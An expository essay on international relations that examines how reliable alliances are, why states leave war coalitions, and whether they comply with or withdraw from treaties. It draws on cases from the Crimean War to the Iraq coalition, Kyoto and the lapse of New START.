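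Storm argues that an alliance that deters attack should count as reliable, and points out that, by these rules, wars have tested only 5 of 19 American defence alliances. The objection to the sample is fair, but peace is also weak evidence of reliability, since rivals might not have attacked even without the alliance. None of these percentages measures the chance that one NATO member would help another.

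### Signing with a state that may not help

States sign treaties even with partners known to be unreliable. Narang and LeVeck (2019), in *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, compare the states that do this to investors who spread their money over several risky assets. In data for 1919 to 2001, they find that states with a reputation for breaking promises are more likely to join multilateral alliances than pacts with a single partner. States that sign bilateral pacts with these unreliable partners also tend to sign more pacts with others.

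If state C has one ally with a 60 percent chance of helping, C has a 40 percent chance of fighting alone. With three such allies that decide independently, that chance falls to 0.4³, or about 6 percent. But if all three fear the same enemy or depend on the same great power, they may all stay out together, and C's risk could stay near 40 percent. Narang and LeVeck therefore expect states to do best by choosing allies that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Free-riding, in which each ally leaves the fighting to the others, also weakens the protection.

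Narang and LeVeck cite the expansion of NATO, whose founders worried that eastern European states would be less reliable and admitted them only after adding several western ones. Huang lists the defence treaties that France signed between the world wars with Belgium, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia, and argues that adding pacts in this way can show rivals how vulnerable a state feels.

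This sorting may help explain the poor record of multilateral alliances after 1945. If unreliable states tend to join large alliances, members of those alliances will break more promises even if the size of an alliance doesn't make its members less reliable.

States can also adjust the terms of the treaty. Narang and LeVeck cite Michaela Mattes's finding that when a partner has broken promises, states write more precise treaties, tie them to other issues and set up more joint military institutions. Leppo's *Crafting Commitment* also finds that a partner's reliability affects how states negotiate a treaty's precision and institutions.

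A broken promise harms a state's reputation more where other states usually keep theirs. LeVeck and Narang adjust their unreliability scores for the rate of violations in a state's region, so Malta's single violation in 1987 gives it a score of 81, while Mali's in 1960 gives it only 6. They find that a state's chance of gaining a new alliance falls immediately after a violation, then recovers over about fifteen years.

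### What changes after the signing

The burden of making an alliance discourages states that expect to break their promises. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* therefore looks for violations among states that lose little by breaking a promise and among states whose circumstances have changed since they made it. Leeds finds both in data for 1816 to 1944. States were more likely to break a promise when their power or their way of making policy had changed since the signing. Major powers and non-democracies were also more likely to break their promises.

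Johnson and Wolford note that a state may value an old commitment less after becoming much stronger or much weaker. A stronger state may no longer need its ally, while a weaker one may have no troops to spare. Major powers perhaps lose less by breaking a promise, because other states will still want their protection.

The finding on power fits both the realist account and bargaining theory, so we can't use it to decide between them. The finding on policymaking adds support for Walt's point about revolutionary governments, because it suggests that a change in who decides can lead a state to break a promise even if its borders and enemies stay the same. But Leeds's data end in 1944, before nuclear weapons and the fall in reliability that later studies found.

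### Whether democracies make better allies

The argument that democracies are more reliable allies starts with audience costs, the political penalties a leader faces at home for breaking a public promise. In a democracy, the opposition can easily attack such a leader, and voters can remove them at the next election. A dictator who controls the press and the army has less to fear. Voters do seem to care about alliances. In *Military Alliances and Public Support for War* (2021), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks ran survey experiments in which Americans were much more willing to defend a country if it was a formal ally.

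Slow procedures should also help democracies keep their promises. A democratic government often needs its legislature to approve a treaty, which requires support beyond the leader's own circle. Legislators who voted for the treaty may object if the government later ignores it, whereas a dictator can reverse policy overnight. But the same procedures can delay aid. If a parliament debates for a month before sending troops, they will arrive too late for an ally that needs them within a week.

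Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued the opposite in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004). Elections regularly bring in leaders who did not sign the treaty and may have campaigned against it. A majority that favoured an alliance in peacetime may also break up when the country has to decide whether to fight.

Suppose a democratic leader would lose 3 by breaking a promise to an ally and a dictator would lose 1. If helping the ally means a net loss of 0.5 for either of them, both help. If the war becomes more dangerous and that loss rises to 2, the dictator stays out but the democratic leader still helps. Then an election brings in a party that cares less about the ally and puts the loss from helping at 3.5, so the democracy stays out too. Its new leaders may also lose less than 3 by breaking the promise, because they did not make it. Audience costs thus help to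 keep a promise in force when the loss from helping rises, but they may not do so when the government changes.

A majority can also shift without an election. For example, a parliament divided equally among interventionists, moderates and isolationists might have to choose between sending troops, sending weapons and doing nothing.

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventionists | Troops | Weapons | Nothing |
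| Moderates | Weapons | Nothing | Troops |
| Isolationists | Nothing | Troops | Weapons |

The isolationists put weapons last because they think half-measures would draw the country into the war without winning it. Two of the three groups prefer sending troops to sending weapons, two prefer sending weapons to doing nothing, and two prefer doing nothing to sending troops. Whatever the parliament chooses, a majority would prefer another option. Its decision may depend on the order of the votes, and a new vote could overturn it even if nobody has changed their mind.

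The evidence on whether democracies are more reliable allies is mixed. Leeds found that democracies broke fewer promises between 1816 and 1944, while Gartzke and Gleditsch reported evidence that democracies were less likely to come to an ally's aid. Nieman and Gibler, in *The Journal of Politics*, find no difference once they account for how dangerous a state's surroundings are. Democracies are concentrated in peaceful regions, where rivals seldom test alliances and members have less reason to break them. Nieman and Gibler suggest that peace may help countries become democratic, because states without threatening neighbours can spend less on their armies and concentrate power less.

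Suppose every state, democratic or not, keeps 80 percent of its promises in safe regions and 50 percent in dangerous ones. If democracies' promises are tested in safe regions 80 percent of the time, democracies will keep 74 percent of them overall. If other states' promises are tested there only 20 percent of the time, those states will keep 56 percent. Researchers could then conclude that democracies are much more reliable, even though the type of government made no difference.

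Democracies may also look reliable because they promise less, as the earlier work of Chiba, Johnson and Leeds suggests. A state that promises only to consult its ally can keep its word without sending troops. A record of keeping such promises would support the idea that democratic leaders fear audience costs, but it would give an ally little reason to expect military help.

A partner's type of government therefore seems a weaker guide to whether it will keep its promise than the danger it would be asked to share. Changes in the partner's power or government since it signed the alliance are also a useful warning, and an ally can observe them before a war begins.

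## When partners leave a war

A state that joins its ally's war can leave before it ends. Suppose A, B and C are fighting the rival. The coalition has a 0.6 chance of winning if C stays and a 0.5 chance if C leaves. If C stays, victory is worth 10 to it, but it loses 3 by fighting on, whatever the outcome. If C leaves and A and B win, C gains 4 because the rival is weaker, but not the full 10 because C has no say in the settlement. Defeat is worth nothing to C whether it stays or leaves. Staying is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 3 = 3 and leaving is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, so C stays.

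After a bad campaign, the two chances fall to 0.4 and 0.3. Staying is now worth 1 to C and leaving is worth 1.2, so C leaves, although its goals have not changed and the burden of fighting has not grown.

Alex Weisiger's *Exiting the Coalition* (2016) looks for such effects in real wars. According to the summary in Mello's *Paths towards coalition defection* (2019), Weisiger argues that states are more likely to abandon their partners when they face defeat and when they fight on separate fronts. A state with its own front can stop fighting without pulling its troops out of a shared line, and the enemy can stop attacking that state while still attacking its partners.

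Realists can easily explain why states leave losing coalitions, as Walt does for Spain and Prussia, which quit the war against revolutionary France. Institutionalists can explain it too, because partners who expect to lose have little future cooperation to protect. The effect of separate fronts seems to favour the institutionalists, since it depends on how a coalition organises its fighting. But states often fight in different places because they want different things, so separate fronts may only be a sign of separate interests.

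### Britain and France in the Crimean War

*Speaking with one voice* (Min 2022) used data on two centuries of interstate wars to study when coalition members negotiate with the enemy during the fighting. It found that whether they negotiate depends on how evenly they share the military effort and how well they are doing in battle. The study compares them to the hunters in the stag hunt, who will probably keep going if they have surrounded the stag but may look for rabbits instead if it has repeatedly injured them.

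Success can also divide partners, because those close to winning may compete for the largest share of the gains. In July 1866, Prussia agreed to a truce with Austria after beating it within weeks. Prussia's ally Italy was still fighting for more Austrian land but soon had to stop as well.

Min's main case is the Crimean War, in which Britain and France fought Russia alongside the Ottoman Empire. The study measures how concentrated a coalition's effort is. A coalition in which one state does everything scores 1, two equal partners score 0.5, and the median coalition scores 0.66. The allies in the Crimea shared the effort more evenly than the median coalition.

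Britain and France had little faith in each other, even as allies in the Crimean War. Lambert explains in *The Anglo-French Crimean War Coalition, 1854–1856* that Britain's navy protected the country without binding alliances, but that Britain needed partners to fight the large armies of other great powers. It preferred temporary coalitions with limited aims. Long before the war ended, both Britain and France expected their coalition to fail soon.

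After the Russian naval base at Sevastopol fell in September 1855, the French emperor wanted to end the Crimean War. British leaders wanted to continue and were planning a naval strike, but doubted that France would stay committed, as James recounts in *Allies in Disarray*. Britain could not replace the French army, and it accepted a joint peace in March 1856. Neither partner deserted the other, but France, which was readier to stop, largely decided when the war ended. Bargaining theory fits this case best, because the partners disagreed about how much to demand from Russia and France's army gave it the stronger position.

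### How an enemy splits a coalition

The rival can also try to persuade C to leave. In the first calculation, staying was worth only 1 more to C than leaving, so an offer worth slightly more than 1 would be enough. This would be a wedge strategy, like the separate deal the rival offered C in peacetime. Crawford (2011), in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, argues that the wedges most likely to have large effects use "selective accommodation", which means making concessions to one opponent to isolate another.

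At a 2022 panel held by CNA, an American defence research organisation, Crawford set out the questions a government should ask before trying to detach one state from another. *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (Lee, 2022) summarises them. The government should first decide which state is its main adversary and which is the target it hopes to detach. It should then judge the target's strategic weight, meaning how much harder the main adversary would be to deal with if the two drew closer.

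The government also needs what Crawford calls reward power. It must be able to outbid the adversary on whatever the target cares about most, and to deliver the reward soon and without anyone else's consent. It should also decide how much to ask of the target, because persuading it to stay neutral may take a far smaller reward than persuading it to change sides. The government's own allies may object to what it offers.

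A member with little at stake may leave in return for a small concession. Suppose victory were worth 8 to C instead of 10, or 3.2 instead of 4 if the others won without its help. Staying would then be worth 1.8 to C and leaving 1.6, so the rival could persuade it to leave with an offer worth just over 0.2. A member on a separate front is also a convenient target, because the rival can offer it a local ceasefire and move the freed troops against the others. But the member that would leave for the smallest offer may not be worth targeting. C's exit lowers the coalition's chance of victory by only 0.1, and the rival might prefer to offer much more to a partner whose exit would lower it by 0.3. Crawford notes that even a very weak member can be valuable to an opponent if the coalition decides by unanimity, as NATO does.

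Threats, like rewards, can make a partner leave. If the rival threatened to attack C harder, raising C's expected losses from fighting from 3 to 4.5, staying would be worth 1.5 and leaving 2, so C would leave. But the threat might also convince C that the rival would attack it later, once C had no partners. If C expected to lose 1 from a later attack, leaving would be worth only 1 and C would stay. A reward is less likely to raise this fear, though C still has to believe that the rival will keep its side of the bargain.

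Some historical cases suggest that rewards can influence which side a state takes. In 1939 Germany offered the Soviet Union territory in eastern Europe and kept it out of a coalition with Britain and France. Britain tried to accommodate Italy in the late 1930s, but Italy joined Germany's war in 1940. Germany could offer other countries' land, as the Allies did when they sought Italy's support in 1915.

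CNA's analysts studied six attempts by Russia or China between 2013 and 2021 to separate American allies from the United States or from one another. The targets were Germany, Greece, Turkey, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines. Only one attempt clearly succeeded, when Russia used arms sales to divide Turkey from the rest of NATO. China's pressure on Australia pushed it closer to the United States. The analysts concluded that rewards generally work better than threats.

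Six cases are few, and threats may have a lower success rate partly because states use them in harder cases. Yasuhiro Izumikawa, whose work the Rising Powers Initiative presents, argues that governments usually prefer rewards, and turn to coercion when the target's alignment with their main enemy poses a grave threat and they have too little to offer. One of the CNA analysts pointed out that the United States helped to split China from the Soviet Union by applying pressure first and offering rewards later.

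### Russia's separate peace

On 5 September 1914 Britain, France and Russia promised one another not to make a separate peace, and not to propose peace terms without prior agreement. Germany soon tried to break this coalition. According to 1914-1918-online's *Peace Initiatives*, it sent offers to the Tsar through a Danish shipping magnate and a former Russian premier. It asked only for small border concessions and for financial and trade treaties, and in other contacts it offered Russia free passage through the Turkish straits. But the Tsar's government thought it would face a revolution if it ended the war without gains in Poland and from the Ottoman Empire.

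Russians' desire for peace helped cause the revolution of March 1917, yet the new Provisional Government also refused to make peace alone. Its leaders feared that a separate peace would let Germany win in the west and then turn on Russia, perhaps restoring the Tsar. This was a commitment problem, because Germany could offer good terms in 1917, but nothing would have made it keep them after it had beaten France and Britain.

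Germany did not offer Russia very good terms either. In talks in Stockholm that spring, a German politician and a Russian diplomat outlined a deal that would have largely restored Russia's 1914 border. But the German chancellor wanted Poland and the Baltic lands freed from Russian control and open to German influence, and the generals wanted to annex some of this territory. Germany was trying to split the coalition but refused to concede much to Russia.

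Russia's Provisional Government asked its allies to work for a general peace without annexations. They mostly ignored it, partly because Russia was by then contributing so little to the war. In July the government attempted an offensive, hoping that success would give it more influence over its allies. The offensive failed badly, and in November the Bolsheviks took power.

The Bolsheviks agreed to an armistice with Germany within weeks. Leon Trotsky, who ran their foreign policy, invited the allies to join the talks. According to *A Path Strewn with Roses* (2019), an episode of the podcast The History of the Twentieth Century, Britain and the United States showed some interest, while France and Italy, which had enemy armies on their soil, refused outright. None of the four took part. The Bolsheviks hoped the talks would set off revolutions elsewhere, and they balked at the German terms. Germany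 then resumed its advance, and on 3 March 1918 the Bolsheviks signed the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, giving up lands with about 55 million people.

Russia had its own front and was losing on it, so its exit fits both of Weisiger's patterns. But the coalition's prospects had improved in one important way when the United States joined the war in April 1917. Britain's top military leader cited the American supply of men as a reason to expect victory. A state may therefore leave because of its own prospects, even if it thinks its partners may well win.

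Military failure alone doesn't explain the timing. The Provisional Government kept refusing a separate peace after the July defeat, while the Bolsheviks sought an armistice almost at once. They cared more about spreading revolution and keeping power than about the old alliance, and Lenin thought further fighting would endanger their rule. This fits a wider finding by Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel that, between 1919 and 1989, non-democracies were more likely to break an alliance after a change in the groups that kept the government in power. Realists can account for this only by treating a state's interests as those of its government and that government's supporters, which may change overnight.

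The 1914 pledge seems to have had little influence. Russia kept it for three years, but both governments before the Bolsheviks feared Germany and revolution, so they had strong reasons to fight on anyway. The Bolsheviks rejected traditional diplomacy and had little reason to care how the allies would judge them for breaking the pledge.

Austria-Hungary wanted to leave the war as badly as revolutionary Russia did. In March 1917 its emperor, Charles, secretly wrote that he would support France's "just claims" to Alsace-Lorraine, which Germany held. The British prime minister saw a chance of a separate peace, but Italy insisted on all the Austrian land the Allies had promised it in 1915. This was the last difficulty on Crawford's list, because the Allies could not offer Austria-Hungary an attractive deal without risking the loss of Italy.

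Charles and his foreign minister also feared that if they deserted Germany, it might invade or cut off economic aid, and that the Allies might break their promises and let Austria-Hungary's neighbours divide up the empire. Austria-Hungary stayed in the war until autumn 1918. The commitment problem helped to hold both sides' coalitions together, because a state that could not trust the enemy's offer had a reason to stay with its partners. Open communication between allies also helped. When Germany put out feelers to Britain and France in September 1917, the two governments told each other. Britain then told Germany that it would have to discuss any proposal with its allies, and the approach came to nothing.

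### Who left Iraq early

The coalition that the United States led into Iraq in 2003 had no common treaty, and most of its members had much less at stake than Russia or Austria-Hungary. Mello studied 51 leaders of 29 democracies that sent troops. Eighteen announced a full withdrawal before the end of May 2008, seven months before the coalition's United Nations mandate expired. The other 33 kept troops there throughout their time in office or withdrew them as the mission ended.

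Mello used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that consistently go with an outcome. He found four such combinations for early withdrawal, and some leaders fit more than one.

| Leader who withdrew early | Examples |
|---|---|
| A new leader from the left | Spain, Australia, Italy |
| A leader whose country had suffered deaths in Iraq | Latvia, Bulgaria, Denmark |
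| A leader not from the left who had sent the troops in the first place | Honduras, Nicaragua, the Netherlands |
| A leader who had sent few troops for the size of the military budget | New Zealand, Norway, Japan |

No election was near in any of the four routes. Mello took this as evidence against the idea that leaders withdraw to avoid losing elections, but the coding exaggerates the pattern. For leaders who withdrew, Mello counted an election only if it came within two months of the announcement, while for leaders who stayed in the war, any national election during their time in office counted, up to the end of May 2008. Leaders who withdrew were therefore much less likely to be coded as facing an election, whatever their motives.

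A rough check suggests that elections made little difference. If countries vote every four years and leaders withdraw at random times, about one in 24 withdrawals should fall in the two months before a vote. That would be fewer than one of the 18 withdrawals, and the actual number was two. Atsushi Tago's earlier study of the years 2003 to 2006, however, found that countries were more likely to leave in election months.

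The raw figures also show little effect from a change of leader. Of the 22 leaders who took office after their country had sent troops, eight (36 percent) withdrew them early, compared with 10 (34 percent) of the 29 leaders who had sent them. Party mattered more. Spain's José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero had campaigned on leaving Iraq, and he brought home 1,300 soldiers less than two months after winning the March 2004 election.

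New leaders seem to have mattered more in other wars than in Iraq. In *Political Leadership Changes and the Withdrawal from Military Coalition Operations, 1946–2001*, Pilster, Böhmelt and Tago (2015) found that a change of leader made early withdrawal more likely. They suggest that new leaders may have different beliefs about intervention, judge an operation's progress more harshly because they did not start it, and owe less to the groups and allies that want it to continue. In Iraq, many of the leaders who had sent troops came under heavy pressure at home as the war went badly, which may have narrowed the gap between them and their successors.

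Deaths had at most a moderate effect on whether leaders withdrew early. Mello's results imply that between 9 and 11 of the 26 leaders whose countries had lost soldiers or civilians did so, compared with 7 to 9 of the other 25. Deaths clearly mattered in some countries. After two Latvian soldiers died on patrol in December 2006, even some within the governing coalition called for Latvia to leave. The Philippines left after insurgents kidnapped a contractor and threatened to behead him. This coercive wedge worked against a member that had a small force and little to gain by staying. Spain is a weaker example. Bombers attacked trains in Madrid three days before its 2004 election, but Zapatero had already promised to withdraw.

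One exit could also lead to another. Honduran troops served in a brigade under Spanish leadership, and Honduras left when Spain did.

Realism and the economic theory of alliances both fit Iraq well. A small member's departure barely changed the coalition's chances of success, because the United States stayed and did most of the fighting. The member could stop spending money and risking soldiers, yet still enjoy whatever security the war produced. Realism also holds that it had little at stake from the start. The commitment problem fits poorly, since nothing suggests that these countries left because they feared a future shift in power.

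### Staying in name

Governments that want to reduce their risks can defect without formally leaving the coalition. In *Varieties of defection strategies from multinational military coalitions*, McInnis argues that researchers wrongly treat defection as a choice between staying and leaving. She defines it as giving up operational responsibility at the expense of the other partners, outside the normal rotation of forces and well before the mission ends.

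Suppose ten states each send 1,000 soldiers to patrol a province, and three of them then confine their soldiers to base. The coalition still has ten members and 10,000 soldiers, but only 7,000 go on patrol. Each of the other seven contingents has to patrol 43 percent more to cover the same ground. Because of the extra work and danger, one of them may decide to stay on base too, which would increase the load on the remaining six.

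Australia withdrew its combat forces from Iraq but left units in supporting roles, and Denmark left a helicopter unit for observation. Mello counts both as early withdrawals, though as weaker cases than a complete exit. According to McInnis's chapter *Understanding Contemporary Military Coalitions and Coalition Defection*, Spain and the Netherlands similarly found less risky ways to stay involved in American-led operations after Spain's government fell over Iraq and the Dutch government fell over Afghanistan.

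A government that keeps only a small unit in a safe place is free-riding, since its partners bear the risks it avoids. But the economic theory of free-riding doesn't explain why it would keep any soldiers in the country at all. Institutionalists answer that a state values its other dealings with the coalition's leader. McInnis, who has worked at the Pentagon, recalls that governments that sent larger and more exposed forces got more access to senior American officials, and could raise matters unrelated to the war with them. A government that keeps a small unit there may hope to preserve some of that access at much lower risk.

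## Whether treaties hold once they cost something

In peacetime, states seem to keep most of their treaties. The American lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that nearly every nation meets nearly all its legal obligations nearly all the time. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, point out that nobody has shown this statistically and that it would be hard to do. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it isn't clear how much credit it should get for that. Chayes and Chayes think the realist claim that states comply only when it suits them is just as hard to test.

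They still find it more useful to assume that states tend to comply. Officials have little time, so they usually follow an existing rule instead of reconsidering whether it is worth following. Their government also helped write the treaty, so the terms probably suit it fairly well. And most officials feel some duty to obey the law.

When states fail to comply with a treaty, Chayes and Chayes seldom blame deliberate cheating. Often the treaty's wording is unclear. For example, the 1972 treaty on missile defences required the Soviet Union and the United States to put new early-warning radars on the edge of their territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably legal, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, which was much harder to justify under the treaty.

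A state may also lack the capacity to comply. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but one that promises to cut sulphur dioxide by 30 percent has to change what power stations and drivers do, which takes laws, inspectors, money and time. People who hold this view recommend clearer rules, technical help and consultation, and see little need for punishment.

These explanations do not account well for compliance with the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, a European agreement on air pollution. Its wording was clear, the parties had enough time, and governments with more political capacity did not comply better.

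### Easy promises and hard ones

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but doubt that it is strong evidence of cooperation. In their analogy, a school orchestra that rehearses less after a budget cut may make no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier music. States likewise choose what they sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break. To interpret a compliance rate, we therefore need to know the depth of the treaties, meaning how far they require states to depart from what they would have done anyway.

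Suppose A and C can both cut their armed forces. Each unit one state cuts is worth 6 to the other, and a state that cuts x units loses x². In a shallow treaty, each cuts 1 unit and gains 6 − 1 = 5 a year. In a deep treaty, each cuts 3 units and gains 18 − 9 = 9 a year.

| | Each state's yearly gain | What a state saves by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow treaty: cut 1 unit | 5 | 1 |
| Deep treaty: cut 3 units | 9 | 9 |

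The deep treaty is worth less than twice as much as the shallow one, but cheating on it saves nine times as much. If the punishment for cheating is to suspend the treaty for a year, cheating on the shallow treaty saves 1 now and loses 5 next year, so even a state with a discount factor of 0.2 would comply. Cheating on the deep treaty saves 9 now and loses 9 next year, so any state that discounts the future at all would cheat. A state with a discount factor of 0.9 would comply with the deep treaty only if the suspension lasted at least two years.

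If A and C know they can't agree on more than a one-year suspension, they will sign the shallow treaty, not the deep one. An observer would then find perfect compliance and weak enforcement, and might wrongly conclude that enforcement doesn't matter. Downs and colleagues get a similar result for tariffs. In their example, two states start with tariffs of 100 percent. They can sustain a 5 percent reduction by threatening two periods of punishment, but even with the threat of permanent punishment they can't sustain a reduction of more than about 37 percent.

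Some of the history fits the view that states comply better with treaties that require little of them. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic weapons, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none. The second, signed in 1979, still allowed the two sides to increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent. Compliance was worse under the more ambitious Washington Naval Treaty. Two American aircraft carriers exceeded their 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent.

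Later nuclear treaties are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished a whole class of missiles, and the first START treaty cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent, both without formal penalties. They reply that these treaties may not have been so deep, because the Soviet Union was changing and might have disarmed anyway. That's plausible, but since nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, it's easy to call one shallow after they have kept it.

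### Montreal and Kyoto

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required rich countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and propellants that were destroying the ozone layer. Downs and colleagues considered it shallow, because most of the early cuts came before states had ratified it. American estimates support their view. In the late 1980s the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancers. Even if no other country had joined, the United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion.

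The protocol later required deeper cuts, though. In 1990 its members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and two years later rich countries moved their deadline to 1996. Members also set up a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs, starting at $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined, which both soon did. Members had also stopped importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, so countries that stayed out lost customers. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and they have phased out nearly 99 percent of the banned chemicals. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

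The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required rich countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 percent below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. It set no limits for developing countries, including China, and had no trade penalty for countries that did not join. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

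Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002 and promised to cut its emissions 6 percent below the 1990 level. By 2009 they were about 17 percent above it. Canada was producing more oil from tar sands, the United States, its main trading partner, had stayed out of the treaty, and a Conservative government that disliked the treaty had replaced the one that ratified it. Under the rules, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a further 30 percent as a penalty. In December 2011 Canada gave the required year's notice that it would withdraw. Its environment minister said that staying in would mean spending 14 billion Canadian dollars on other countries' emission credits. The withdrawal took effect about two weeks before the first period ended, so Canada never faced the penalty.

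All 36 countries that took full part in the Kyoto Protocol's first period met their targets, nine of them partly by buying credits. Yet global carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. The targets were easy for Russia and much of eastern Europe because their emissions had collapsed along with their economies before the treaty existed. The United States and Canada would have had to change much more, but the United States never ratified the treaty and Canada withdrew. Canada's exit doesn't lower the compliance rate because, as Chayes and Chayes note, a state that withdraws lawfully hasn't broken the treaty.

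Trade penalties probably helped the Montreal Protocol succeed, especially with countries that had little to gain from protecting the ozone layer. But the low cost of the cuts seems to have made such penalties possible. Governments could restrict trade in CFCs without harming much of their economies, and industry soon had substitutes. A comparable penalty in the Kyoto Protocol would have had to cover nearly everything that countries make with fossil fuels, and its members might not have agreed to impose it.

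### Recent exits

States have since left or lost several treaties that they had kept for years.

| Treaty | Exit | Notice required | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | United States, August 2019 | Six months | Alleged Russian cheating, and Chinese missiles outside the treaty |
| Landmine ban | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, December 2025; Finland, January 2026; Poland, February 2026 | Six months, or until the end of a war if that is later | The threat from Russia |
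| Paris Agreement | United States, January 2026 | One year | The party in power |
| New START | Expired, February 2026 | None at expiry; three months to leave earlier | War in Ukraine, lost inspections and China's growing arsenal |

The INF Treaty banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violating the treaty too. Meanwhile China, which had never joined, had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. The United States cited both problems when it withdrew, and about two weeks later it tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. The alleged Russian violation gave it a legal and diplomatic reason to leave, but because of China's missiles it would have had a reason to want its own even if Russia had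 complied.

NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The United States left the treaty five years after accusing Russia of violating it, which fits this complaint. The delay also suggests that the United States still found the treaty useful or hoped to bring Russia back into compliance. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the accusation rested on American intelligence that Russia could dispute.

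New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The two countries could extend it only once, by up to five years. According to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, some experts wanted President Biden to offer a shorter extension, on condition that Russia negotiate over weapons the treaty did not cover. In 2021, he extended it for the full five years without conditions. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. Russia said it would still respect the limits.

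American officials said that Russia might have slightly exceeded New START's warhead limit in 2024, but they saw no large breach. In game theory, both sides would be expected to start building up well before the treaty expired in February 2026, because they knew the date in advance. But missiles and submarines take years to build, and each side could expect the other to respond after the treaty expired. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the treaty lapsed without a formal extension. President Trump wanted a new agreement and had long wanted China to be part of one. China had about 600 warheads and was adding more, so a limit on only the United States and Russia no longer suited the United States as well.

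The landmine ban is a much simpler case. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave up a cheap defensive weapon when an invasion seemed unlikely. Russia, which never joined the ban, later used mines heavily in Ukraine. The five states decided to leave the treaty because mines had become more valuable to them. The treaty's terms had not changed, and none of the five accused another member of cheating.

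The mine ban treaty's exit clause may have hurried the states that left. A member that is at war when its six months' notice runs out has to stay until the war ends. The drafters wanted to keep the ban in force when states would most want to use mines, but the clause gave a government that feared war a reason to leave while it was still at peace. Ukraine was already at war and could not leave. In 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty. Its border is much shorter than Finland's, so mines may be less useful to it, but its decision shows that the threat from Russia did not alone determine whether a state left.

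The Paris Agreement of 2015 is shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. Each country sets its own climate target, and there is no penalty for missing it. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 after a change of president, and gave notice in January 2025, after another change, that it would leave again. It could have stayed in and set a weak target, so the cost of complying can't explain much of the decision to leave. President Trump had campaigned against the agreement, and leaving it was a visible way to reject his predecessor's climate policy. A shallow treaty may be easy to comply with, but a government also loses little by leaving it.

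### How often states leave organisations

Exits like these are rare among formal international organisations, which have a founding treaty, a permanent staff and at least three member states. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. The number has not risen in recent years, even though there are many more organisations to leave. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, they add that only 90 of 534 organisations have lost a member this way, and that withdrawals occurred in 2 percent of country-years, meaning that a typical country leaves an organisation in about one year out of fifty.

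States are more likely to leave international organisations when their preferences have moved away from those of other members, and when their power is declining. The finding on declining power fits bargaining theory, in which a state has reason to act before it grows weaker. Governments led by populists or nationalists are not consistently more likely to leave, though they may complain more. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also find no link between an organisation's authority and exits from it, but other researchers do, particularly among democracies.

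Many withdrawals are attempts to bargain. By some calculations, governments carry out only about 10 percent of their threats to leave, and about half of those that leave come back. In 2018 the United States announced that it would quit the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs for itself and withdrew the threat before the waiting period ended. The waiting period gave the other members time to make an offer. We can't tell from the treaty exits in the table how often this works, because they don't include states that changed their minds.

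Exit clauses can also make cooperation easier to start. *Insuring the weak* (Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans) argues that a weak state is more willing to join an organisation it could freely leave if stronger members later changed the rules against it. The paper finds some support for this in organisations created between 1945 and 2014.

*Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) finds that after countries leave international organizations, firms that assess political risk tend to downgrade them, other states sign fewer treaties with them, and the countries that left are less likely to win a temporary seat on the Security Council. This is some evidence for the reputational penalties that realists doubt. But states that leave have often already fallen out with the other members, which could itself lead to fewer treaties and seats.

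Weyrauch (2021) notes in *Exit from intergovernmental organizations* that most governments stay in an organisation even when diverging preferences give them reason to leave, and suggests that coalition partners or other domestic opponents may stop them. The figures on organisations don't cover the Paris Agreement or treaties without a permanent staff, such as New START. Weyrauch cites the legal scholar Laurence Helfer's finding that between 1975 and 2004 a state left some multilateral agreement about once every ten days. Some of those exits were routine, as when a state replaced an old convention with a newer one, but they suggest that states leave treaties more readily than organisations.

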